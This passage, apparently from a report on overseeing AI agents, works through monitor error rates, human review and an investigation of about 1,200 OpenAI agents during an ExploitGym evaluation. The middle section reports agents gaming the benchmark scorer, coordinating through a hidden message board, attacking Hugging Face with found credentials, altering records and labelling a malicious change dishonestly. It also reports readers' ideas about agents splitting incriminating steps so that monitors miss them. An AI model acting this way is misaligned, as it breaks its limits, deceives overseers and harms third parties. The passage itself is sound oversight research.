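An estimate of recall applies only to the monitor, system and mix of work it was measured on. Suppose the invoice company's monitor catches 90% of failures on ordinary invoices and 50% on scanned ones. If a quarter of failures involve scans, overall recall is 80%. A large supplier then switches to paper, and scans account for 60% of failures. Recall falls to 66%, although the monitor hasn't changed. Reviewers now confirm an average of 16.5 out of 25 failures a day. If the company still divides by 0.8, it will conclude that failures have fallen to about 21 a day.

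Longer runs could have a similar effect. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which three judges of web-browsing agents recognised 84% to 88% of the successes in the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. Length may not be the cause, since long runs differ from short ones in other ways, but a recognition rate measured on short runs would still have been far too high for long ones.

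Changing an agent's model can also change the judge's error rates. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had one judge mark biology answers from two models and measured its quality as recall minus the false-alarm rate, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. The judge scored 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but when Fiedler used the same error rates for both models, the corrected estimate put Gemma 22 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. If the company replaced the model behind its matching agent and kept the old error rates, it could mistake an improvement for a decline.

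Replacing the judge takes less work than replacing an agent. The company can run a new judge on the old labelled runs and calculate its error rates without anyone reading more runs. If an agent changes, the old runs don't show the new agent's kinds of mistakes, so people have to label new ones. The company also has to rerun the planted faults, which takes days, and restart the random audit from zero. If it changes a model every three months, it will have read only about 2,300 unflagged runs before each change, and even if all of them are sound, recall could be as low as 24%.

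## When there is too much to read: the investigation of 1,200 agents

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were OpenAI's own, running in an evaluation rather than a customer's deployment. The people who investigated the break-in faced the same problem as the invoice company, but it was much harder because a single transcript could take a person weeks to read.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. In an estimated 30–40% of the target programs, that flaw can't be used to break in. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but on July 8 some of them found that they could leave messages for one another in an internal store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used it as a message board, mostly to share ways of cheating on their tasks. On July 10, one of them found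 working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face's systems the next day, and Hugging Face locked out the last of them on July 13.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the records with OpenAI's permission and describe their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

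### Handing the reading to agents

The investigators' final data consisted of a copy of 1.2 million message board entries and about 1,300 transcripts. They recovered over 70,000 messages and files from the entries. Each transcript contained one agent's actions and full chain of thought.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was 2 million, one transcript would contain 1.5 million words and take 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading the whole set would take one person about 65 years of full-time work. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits, during which they also questioned nine of its researchers.

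They therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These analysis agents often managed sub-agents, which managed further sub-agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the inquiry used about $400,000 of model time, which OpenAI supplied free. That is around $300 per transcript, compared with 10 cents for a judge to read one invoice run in full. Much of the difference is because the transcripts were longer than an invoice run, but the analysis agents also read the same transcripts many times with different questions.

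The investigators did much of this work in sweeps. For each sweep, they chose one behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or trying to warn a human, and had the model look for it in every part of every transcript. The model listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated each one's importance from 1 to 5. An analysis agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of others, returned to some transcripts for context, and wrote up its conclusions.

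The investigators ran 12 sweeps over the full set of transcripts but had no time to use much of the final analysis from three of the sweeps. Delegating the reading had reduced billions of tokens to well over a thousand pages, which was still too much for three people to read.

### What counting showed

The investigators could answer some questions without anyone interpreting the messages. The agents had adopted consistent labels, such as "ASK" at the start of a question, so a program could sort most entries by matching text patterns.

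| Kind of message | Number, July 7–13 |
|---|---|
| Information or ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions or requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination, such as instructions to wait or stop | 3,810 |
| Automatic logs | 3,115 |

The investigators had to choose carefully what to count. Agents split each file across an average of 179 entries, so file fragments made up 87% of the 1.2 million entries. A chart of entries per hour would mostly have shown file transfers. When the investigators counted messages instead, they found mostly questions and requests on the first evening. Messages sharing information became more common later, and total traffic peaked on July 11.

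The group formed quickly. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours 76 agents had posted 1,953. Many more joined on July 10 and 11, but OpenAI was launching new batches of agents on those days, so the growth curve reflects both the board's spread among running agents and a rise in the number of agents that could find it.

A chart of when each agent was active showed how agents joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began, over 90% soon took part. By the afternoon of July 11, the attack accounted for about 60% of messages and files, and about 90% of the messages that the model classified as highly important. The model judged importance by how much a message changed what its readers did next, so volume alone understated how completely the group had switched to the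 attack.

One agent was also central to the traffic, sending about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received work that could be traced back to it. Both figures come from model classifications and are uncertain, but they illustrate structure that a count of total messages would miss.

Activity then fell sharply. The attack had produced little that helped the agents cheat, but a large fraction of them had also stopped simultaneously at about 01:30 on July 12. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably shut them down, but don't know which one. Someone looking only at message counts might have concluded that the agents had stopped on their own.

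The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues had to estimate those to put events in order. They worked from moments when an agent had seen the time, for example by asking its computer for the date. In about 139,000 tests, they hid one known time and estimated it from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was nine hours off. Because known times tend to cluster, the tests are also a poor measure of accuracy in stretches with few of them. The estimates are accurate enough for an hourly chart, but not always for working out which of two agents did something first.

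None of these counts could explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, an early press account, reported that they were trying to steal test solutions. But Wijk and colleagues concluded that most agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

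The investigators relied on an analysis agent that read 100 transcripts from agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and in task solutions or other agents' records in 89. When it had to name one primary motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely, and many agents clearly had both motives, so the ranking is less certain than the finding that both were common.

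### The outage that came first

On July 4, agents used the package store so heavily that it went down, and a security investigation began the next day. OpenAI paused some evaluations while it dealt with a flaw that had given agents administrator access to the store. It switched to a fresh copy of the store on July 6 and approved restarting experiments on July 7. By the afternoon of July 8, agents were leaving one another messages again.

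Although the outage was a crude signal, it led people to a serious security flaw. But the amount of traffic couldn't show what the traffic was for. The repair dealt with administrator access, while the new message board needed only the permissions that agents used to install software. OpenAI's own investigation was outside the scope of the inquiry, so Wijk and colleagues could not judge whether its staff should have found and closed this second route in the first week of July.

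OpenAI says the switch also erased every message left in the old store. The investigators saw one transcript from before the switch, which showed agents already using a message board on June 26. Anyone who resets a shared resource after an alarm should copy its contents first, because the messages may explain the traffic.

OpenAI took at least a week after the first misbehaviour to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, according to The Decoder. In the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong, readers debated whether a monitor that read each agent's reasoning would have caught the attack sooner. One reader thought it probably would have, because agents wrote excitedly about finding the message board, but worried that future agents might show less excitement and divide the incriminating steps among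 themselves, so that no single transcript looked alarming. Another argued for collecting records from every system the agents could reach and checking those records for coordination.

These are opinions, but the outage gives some support to the last one. The first sign of trouble came from the shared store, where the combined effect of many agents was visible.

### Checking how much was missing

The investigators needed to know how much of the group's activity their transcripts covered before they could say what the group had done. They began their first visit with about 80 transcripts, and OpenAI then added about 200 more. OpenAI had assembled the combined set of about 285 by searching for known signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address or of the security flaws the agents had used.

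The investigators could test this selection against the message board, which was a separate record of the same events. If the transcripts were complete, every message on the board would also appear in the transcript of the agent that wrote it. The investigators drew 100 messages at random and had an analysis agent look for the author of each. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the analysis agent found the author for only three of these.

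That put coverage of the attack at 20%, but with 15 messages the 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 45%. OpenAI searched more carefully and found six of the 15 authors. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. It estimated coverage at roughly 30% after allowing for some authors the search had missed.

The investigators had told OpenAI in their second draft that they might be missing important events. OpenAI invited them back and supplied the transcripts of every ExploitGym run from July 7 to 13 that mentioned the message board's location. This simpler selection rule produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set.

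| | First set | Combined final set |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | About 285 | About 1,300 |
| How OpenAI chose them | Known signs of the intrusion | Any mention of the message board, plus the first set |
| Messages traced | About 300 about the attack | 100 on any subject |
| Messages found in the transcripts | 25% | 93% |
| Estimated coverage | Roughly 30% | A bit over 90% |

For about six of the remaining messages in the final test, the analysis agent found the likely author but not the moment of writing. Some transcripts stopped too early, and others had lost part of the record when the agent's container (its sealed-off working environment) was reset. Wijk and colleagues therefore estimate that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the surviving transcripts record only a bit over 90% of it. A separate calculation, based on how long the resets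 lasted, suggested that resets had removed 3–4% of the agents' activity, which is consistent with the tracing result.

The test has three weaknesses. The sample was small, so the 95% interval around 93 out of 100 runs from about 86% to 97%. The test also relied on an analysis agent to find who wrote each message, so coverage would look too low if that agent missed an author and too high if it made a false match. Finally, the test could detect missing agents only if they wrote messages on the main board. The agents had other ways to communicate, including at least one earlier board, although Wijk and colleagues believe these carried a small minority of the traffic.

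Even so, the check kept the investigators from making the serious mistake of treating the 285 transcripts as the whole group. A search for known signs of intrusion finds the agents that carried out known steps, but it can miss those that organised the work, passed on information or pursued a different project that led to the attack. Conclusions drawn from those transcripts alone would have described only the agents that OpenAI already knew how to look for.

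The missing transcripts affected how the investigators understood the ones they had. Until the third visit, they thought "PHASEONE", which appeared all over the message board, was a stage in a large project. With the fuller set, they could trace messages to both their writers and their readers, and they learned that PHASEONE was an agent's name. It usually referred to the agent that sent about a tenth of the assignments. They had also been unsure how sophisticated the group's coordination was, and they could now follow its projects from beginning to end for the first time.

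The invoice company could make the same mistake. Suppose the matching agent writes a note on order 7731 approving the name Hartwell Supplies, and the note leads to 40 bad payments. A search for transfers to the Hartwell Supplies bank account would return those 40 runs but miss the earlier run in which the agent wrote the note. It would be better to collect every run that read or changed the order. The company could then draw random entries from the order database's log and check whether each one appears in a collected trace. If a third don't, the search has missed part of the incident.

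### What the analysis agents got wrong

The investigators had nearly complete records, but the AI agents they used to analyze them made mistakes. One agent left out a large amount of data while preparing a chart for an early draft, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. When the investigators asked an agent to look for anything interesting, many of its claims did not hold up under scrutiny, although it found some real examples of conflict between agents.

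A less obvious problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and labelled it temporary diagnostics. The analysis agent's account didn't make clear that the change was malicious and the label dishonest. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it made the error worse by saying that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

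Wijk and colleagues warn that their anecdotes may therefore be too favorable to the agents, or may make the group seem more impressive and better coordinated than it was. The bias could differ in direction between findings, so they couldn't simply correct for it.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, making up about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators did not notice it lying in its analysis, but they doubt they would have caught it if it had lied. Several LessWrong readers considered this the weakest part of the method, and one asked whether the investigators could have used another developer's model. Wijk and colleagues don't say whether that was an option.

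Agents had also altered parts of some records, and automated scans for these changes missed cases that the investigators already knew about. METR has since argued that companies should treat the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical infrastructure, which is a strong reason to store logs where agents can't access them.

#### Unknown error rates

The methodology appendix gives no overall recall or false-alarm rate for the sweeps, only limited evidence of their accuracy. The sweep for agents that considered warning a human returned ten results, of which three to six were real. This precision of 30–60% did little harm because people could read all ten. None of the agents in the real cases went on to warn anyone. The number of cases the sweep missed is unknown.

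A pattern-matching search for one kind of automatic message returned 351 results, but Wijk and colleagues expect most to be false positives, because the wording of a message couldn't show what had triggered it. In another test, a model sorted messages into 56 kinds of work and confused two of the broad categories so often that the investigators merged them.

Some of the main findings are therefore firmer than others. The count of 1,200 participants comes largely from a text search that anyone with the transcripts could repeat. The count of 700 attackers is less certain because it depends on a model's judgement of what each agent was doing. The claim that agents almost never considered warning a human is weaker still, since it depends on the sweep having found nearly every case.

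The previous section's methods could in principle have provided the missing recall figure, but a random audit would have been very slow. If the model read transcripts in passages of 200,000 tokens, a person would need ten hours to check one passage. Planting known examples in copies of a few transcripts would have been faster.

#### Why spot checks were hard

The investigators tried to verify the analysis agents' work by reading the passages it was based on, but those passages often made little sense on their own. For example, the first message on the main board asked for ideas about a task with "no consumer". A reader had to know this meant that no other part of the target program used the flawed code's output. Many later messages were strings of abbreviations, agent names and task numbers.

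The analysis agents' reports were long and often hard to follow, and the most important findings did not always come first. A person could check that a quotation existed but still not know whether it was typical or what had happened just before it.

The investigators also wrote parts of their report away from OpenAI's offices, without access to the transcripts. One passage describes an agent reluctantly deciding to run an experiment that would probably make it fail its task. The analysis agent had not made clear whether it had confirmed that the experiment was run, and by then the investigators couldn't check. Investigators should keep access to the records until they finish writing, since writing often reveals which facts still need checking.

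Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher, given similar instructions and enough time, would have avoided most of these errors and written more useful accounts. They also say that a similar inquiry would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. Both judgements are plausible, because enough time would have meant decades of reading. Wijk and colleagues did not test their judgement about human researchers by having people and analysis agents read the same passages, though comparing even a few dozen passages would have been useful.

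### What later inquiries would need

On July 28, the day before the investigators agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for how outside researchers should investigate incidents like this one. According to The Decoder, METR proposed much broader access than the August inquiry received.

| What METR proposed | What the inquiry had |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved and trying to reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of the model behind about 95% of the agents |
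| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | Transcripts covering a bit over 90% of message-board activity in one week |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searching the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

For an even deeper investigation, METR suggests removing parts of the training data and seeing how the resulting model behaves. It also accepts that a narrower first investigation can give the public basic facts sooner, as happened in August.

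Companies have allowed longer access in other cases. In early 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring of agents, and METR and Redwood employees later spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. The employees found new vulnerabilities at both companies. But they were testing monitoring systems rather than investigating an incident, so a company might not allow three weeks with records as sensitive as these.

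The LessWrong readers complained most strongly about OpenAI's control over the inquiry. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed to only seven questions and could remove non-public information from the published text. It could also refuse to invite the same people next time. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their worry about discouraging companies from allowing such inquiries influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions and state that, apart from the redactions they marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions.

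To its credit, OpenAI twice invited the investigators back. Without the second return, they would have had to rely on about 30% of the relevant activity. However, a completeness check can test only the records within its scope. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after July 13, but the figure of a bit over 90% applies to neither period.

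The lack of access to the main model limited the inquiry in another way. A transcript records what an agent did and wrote under one set of conditions, but investigators often have to change the conditions to find out why the agent acted as it did. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a test in which Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, broke an instruction to use only one tool after that tool stopped working properly. Confusion is a more likely explanation than deception, because the behaviour disappeared when the instructions explained what to do if the tool failed. In another test, Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, often cheated by copying known answers into its solution. It stopped when it had to write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing so.

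A similar test might help explain the Hugging Face attack. The agents already had a way to produce the correct answer to any task, but they wrongly expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. Investigators could repeat the tasks and tell the agents that the scorer checks only the answer. If the agents then stopped looking for ways to trick the scorer, their mistaken expectation probably caused much of what followed. Nobody can run that test on the main model for now, because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted it and barred even its own researchers from using it.

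## Deciding what goes to a person

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack gave most of the reading to AI agents but decided what to look for and which of the agents' claims to believe. The invoice company has to divide the work similarly every day. It should save its reviewers' time for decisions that a program makes badly or that a person has to answer for.

### Five decisions that need people

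New kinds of failure are hard to recognise automatically because a monitor checks only for what its designers thought of. Models can already draft lists of failure types from traces, and better models will probably do much of this work. For now, they are more likely than an experienced clerk to treat Hartwell Supplies and Hartwell Services, for example, as the same firm.

People also have to supply the labels the company uses to check its monitors. Model judges can agree closely with one another and still disagree with experts, so a second judge's agreement doesn't show that the first is right. With a more accurate judge, the company would need fewer human labels, but it would still need some evidence of the judge's accuracy that didn't come from a similar model, and it would still have to decide what counts as a failure.

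Deciding whether an unusual act was authorised is partly a problem of missing information. Suppose the payment agent pays an invoice three weeks early. The purchasing manager may have promised this in an email that isn't in the trace, and a model with access to the email could find the promise. But if nobody promised anything, the agent may have paid early because the supplier wrote that it was close to bankruptcy. If no rule covers this, someone with authority over the company's money has to decide whether the agent's choice was defensible, even if a better model could set out the arguments.

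People also have to weigh harms. Holding a suspicious payment protects the company, but a small supplier may need the money for wages. A model might estimate both losses better than a reviewer could, but the company still has to choose how much the supplier's loss should count against its own. The supplier also needs to be able to complain to someone who can change the decision.

Software can often decide by itself to stop one run, but stopping the whole system is a much bigger decision. At the usual failure rate, stopping for a day would prevent 25 bad payments, worth $50,000 in total, but delay 49,975 good ones. That would be worthwhile only if the delay cost less than about $1 per good payment. If a fault raised the number of bad payments to 500 a day, the limit would rise to about $20. A program can do this arithmetic, but nobody can sue it or call it before a regulator, so a named manager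 should be responsible for stopping the system, with a deputy for nights and holidays.

### The case against relying on people

People may be bad at this work, and working with agents may make them worse. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people can't properly oversee most agents, because the agents produce plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can follow. An agent then asks for approval from a user who mainly wants the task finished, so approving becomes a habit. The user also does less of the underlying work and gradually loses the skill needed to judge it.

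Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well, and may train on it. Tired users tend to approve confident accounts that are easy to skim, so training could lead agents to write more of them, and users would then check even less. The invoice company could create a small version of this loop by tuning its judge on the reviewers' decisions, because each real failure that a tired reviewer dismissed would make the judge less likely to flag similar ones.

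This position paper reviews other research and does not measure the feedback loop. Interviews support some of its description of how people work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers who used coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. Most never made a point of reading an agent's reasoning as it worked. Afterwards, some assumed that the agent had followed its plan, or that code was correct because it had passed its tests. The developers also found it hard to review code they hadn't written, and had to review it again after each correction. Passi is an author of both papers, so they are not fully independent.

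#### Confidence without detection

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people catch mistakes that trigger no warning. Thirty-six people each used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed the automatic checks, and in two it passed the checks but contained a hidden defect. The researchers told participants in advance that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

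In the first three tasks, participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects. After seeing how their solutions had performed, they fixed 51% in the next three. In 79% of the cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they caught the defect, although they probably spent some of that time repairing the code.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. With so few cases, the size of the drop is very uncertain.

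Participants with advanced Python skills fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, though one group had only seven people and the other six. How often participants used AI agents made no detectable difference. If using agents erodes skill, as Mitchell and colleagues fear, people may become worse at finding mistakes.

#### Trusting the machine's verdict

Experts can over-trust AI too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the system credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to the review, wrong suggestions cut accuracy from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced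 ones. The system was simulated and made mistakes often, so the percentages may not hold in a clinic.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of machine advice with 223 health professionals. Correct advice made an accurate decision far more likely, but wrong advice made people less accurate than they were unaided. For the invoice company, the most dangerous advice is a judge's statement that a bad run is clean, because a reviewer who believes it will let the payment go through.

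#### Looking for something that is almost never there

People often miss things that seldom appear. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite a simulated baggage search in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 participants search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most of the misses to lapses of attention.

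This should not be a serious problem when reviewers read alerts, since 20 of the day's 70 alerts are real. It could be severe in the random audits, where only about 1 run in 10,000 contains a serious failure. Reading a run for 15 minutes is very different from searching an image for a few seconds, so the fourfold figure should not be applied directly to invoices.

#### Approving one action at a time

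Approval prompts produce some of the worst results. Claude Code's users approve nearly all of them. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or turned off prompts for shell commands.

Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the sessions and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those where a classifier made the decisions. Users chose their own mode, so differences in the work could explain some of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

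Together, these findings are a strong argument against asking people to approve every action, but a weaker one against the invoice company's arrangement, because its reviewers don't need the payment to go through.

#### Whether the problem will solve itself

Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will learn to oversee agents as they learnt to judge search results, because a search engine only returns pages to evaluate, whereas an agent's user has to follow a plan while the agent carries it out. Dissanayake and colleagues' results suggest that practice alone isn't enough, since frequent users of agents were no better at finding defects. Participants did improve after seeing their results, though growing familiarity with the study could also explain the improvement.

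Mitchell and colleagues dispute a more radical objection, that better-aligned models will make human oversight unnecessary. They argue that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on people's preferences can't be relied on to produce them, since people often prefer fluent, agreeable answers to ones that encourage scrutiny. Even a model that never made mistakes would leave the supplier with nobody to hold responsible.

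### Designing the review queue

Showing the evidence beside each alert has had mixed results. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 people a new display of a web-browsing agent's work, which set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The participants found errors faster than with the old display, but their overall accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

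The kind of evidence matters too. In an earlier study by the same researchers, an agent's log listed three items as added to a food order, and the participant believed it although the browser showed only two. An alert about the Hartwell run should therefore show the invoice and the original search result, so that the reviewer can check the matching agent's account against them.

Reviewers could also record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Mitchell and colleagues, citing earlier research, recommend this to stop people from anchoring on the machine's answer, but they did not test it on agent runs. Reading the day's 70 alerts this way takes 17.5 hours, whereas reading them with the judge's quoted evidence might take only 3.5 hours. The 14-hour difference is enough time for 56 other readings.

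Another remedy is to mix known failures into the queue. Airports do this by adding fake images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the method on students looking for particular letters among similar ones. Real targets appeared in only a small share of searches, so the researchers added searches with known targets and gave feedback after each. In one of the four experiments, the share of real targets that students found rose from 68% to 76%, with no significant change in false alarms. In another, students looked for two letters and did no better at finding a letter that never appeared in the added searches.

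Other results are less encouraging. Chen and Howe compared two readers per image with a single reader who also received many known targets, which kept the workload the same. With the known targets, people found more real targets but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they became better at telling targets from non-targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies tested earlier, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. That might still be worthwhile for the invoice company, where a false alarm during an audit usually delays a payment by a day.

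Alerts can also give reviewers a reason to take each run seriously. If the company puts alerts and random audits in one unlabelled queue, roughly a quarter of the runs will contain a serious failure. But the alerts include only failures that the monitor can catch. The company should plant the kinds the monitor tends to miss, such as missing currencies, since Becker and colleagues found no benefit for targets that people had never practised on.

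Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular work without AI. Dewis and colleagues' finding about wandering attention indirectly supports breaks and rotation, but it is not a test of either on people who review agents. The work without AI need not take long. Each reviewer could match a few invoices by hand every week, which would also remind them how confusing supplier names can be.

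Finally, a reviewer needs the authority to hold a payment immediately. Otherwise, the payment may go out even after the reviewer has spotted a mistake. Mitchell and colleagues add that reviewers shouldn't benefit from the output they approve or have to meet volume targets. So a manager whose bonus depends on prompt payment shouldn't be the one to overrule a hold.

Planted failures can also help detect fatigue, because a reviewer who misses several in a row may need a break. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could reuse the data to assess performance. The company should tell reviewers about the planted failures and keep the scores out of their appraisals.

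### A plan for 96 readings

The table divides the reviewers' day into 15-minute readings. An open reading, in which a reviewer goes through a whole run without a checklist, takes 45 minutes and so counts as three.

| Use | Ordinary day | After a model update | After an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 70 | 46 | 48 |
| Random audits of unflagged runs | 12 | 36 | 0 |
| Planted failures | 2 | 2 | 0 |
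| Open reading | 12 (4 runs) | 12 (4 runs) | 48 (16 runs) |
| Total | 96 | 96 | 96 |

On an ordinary day, the alerts come first because reading them prevents losses. Reading all 70 costs $1,400. The reviewers avert $40,000 in losses if they recognise all 20 real failures, or $32,000 if they recognise 80% of them.

The 12 random audits a day would find a serious failure only about once every 832 days, so they are mainly useful for measuring common mistakes. They cover 360 unflagged runs a month. If 18 of those runs contain a particular lesser mistake, the estimated rate of that mistake is 5%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 8%.

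The company can use the two planted failures a day to measure the reviewers' recall. If they catch 48 of the month's 60, their recall on those kinds of failure is 80%, with an interval from about 68% to 88%. The company could also test whether reviewers trust verdicts too much by showing a false "clean" verdict on half of the planted runs and no verdict on the rest.

Open reading is how the company finds failures that aren't on its list. Three of the four runs read each day should be ones somebody has reason to doubt, such as a run with a reversed payment or an unusual pattern of messages. The fourth should be random, because some failures never arouse suspicion. The reading costs $240 a day and will often find nothing. But if it uncovered a failure type that causes one bad payment a day, and a new check then caught 80% of those, the company would save $1,600 a day from then on.

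After a model update, the old error rates may no longer apply. The company can triple its random audits for ten days and collect 360 in that time instead of in a month. To make time for them, the reviewers read only 46 alerts a day, and the company holds the payments linked to the other 24. After ten days, the backlog is 240 alerts, which the reviewers can clear in just over nine days if they use all 26 of their other daily readings for it. Most suppliers will tolerate the delay if their invoices aren't due for 30 days, but the reviewers should start with the earliest due dates.

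An incident calls for a different split of the reviewers' time. Suppose a misleading note on order 7731 has led to 40 bad payments. Two reviewers stop reading alerts and instead read 16 whole runs a day, starting with those that read or changed the order. Random audits stop for a few days because they would almost never include an affected run. The other two reviewers read 48 alerts, and the company holds the payments behind the remaining 22. Once the reviewers understand the failure, the company should add copies of it to the planted runs.

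### Matching review to risk

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that engineering budgets, rather than risk, currently determine what companies monitor. An agent that runs compliance checks on a loan application, they say, needs far closer attention than one that summarises meeting notes. They are comparing separate deployments, but the invoice company can also match monitoring to risk within one system.

| Risk | Payments | Review |
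|---|---|---|
| Low | Under $500, to an account the company has paid before | Automatic monitoring, with alerts reviewed after payment |
| Medium | Larger payments to known accounts | The company holds any payment that raises an alert |
| High | Over $100,000, or the first payment to any account | The employee who ordered the goods confirms the payment first |

The Hartwell payment was only $4,180, but it would have counted as high-risk because the company had never paid that account. Nobody could have confirmed it, since nobody had ordered the goods. The confirmations would be spread across many employees, each of whom would see only a few and would know what they had bought. If each employee had to confirm dozens a day, they would probably start approving out of habit, like Claude Code's users. Risk levels also reflect only the dangers somebody predicted, so random audits should cover all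 three levels.

The law sets some of these levels. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of systems the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but probably not ones that pay suppliers' invoices. In 2026, the EU postponed the start of these duties. The start dates in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* are now 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I.

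Oversight has to match the system's risk, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in a form that enables its overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output
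- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. A second person may add less protection than the rule implies. Chen and Howe cite earlier research that found that when one searcher misses a target, the other tends to miss it too.

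Knowing about automation bias may not protect reviewers much either. The participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study knew that the checks were incomplete, but still missed most of the hidden defects in the first round. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that the Act gives providers and deployers unequal responsibility for reducing the bias. A provider can warn a bank's reviewers about trusting the system too much and give them a stop button, but the bank decides how many alerts they must clear an hour.
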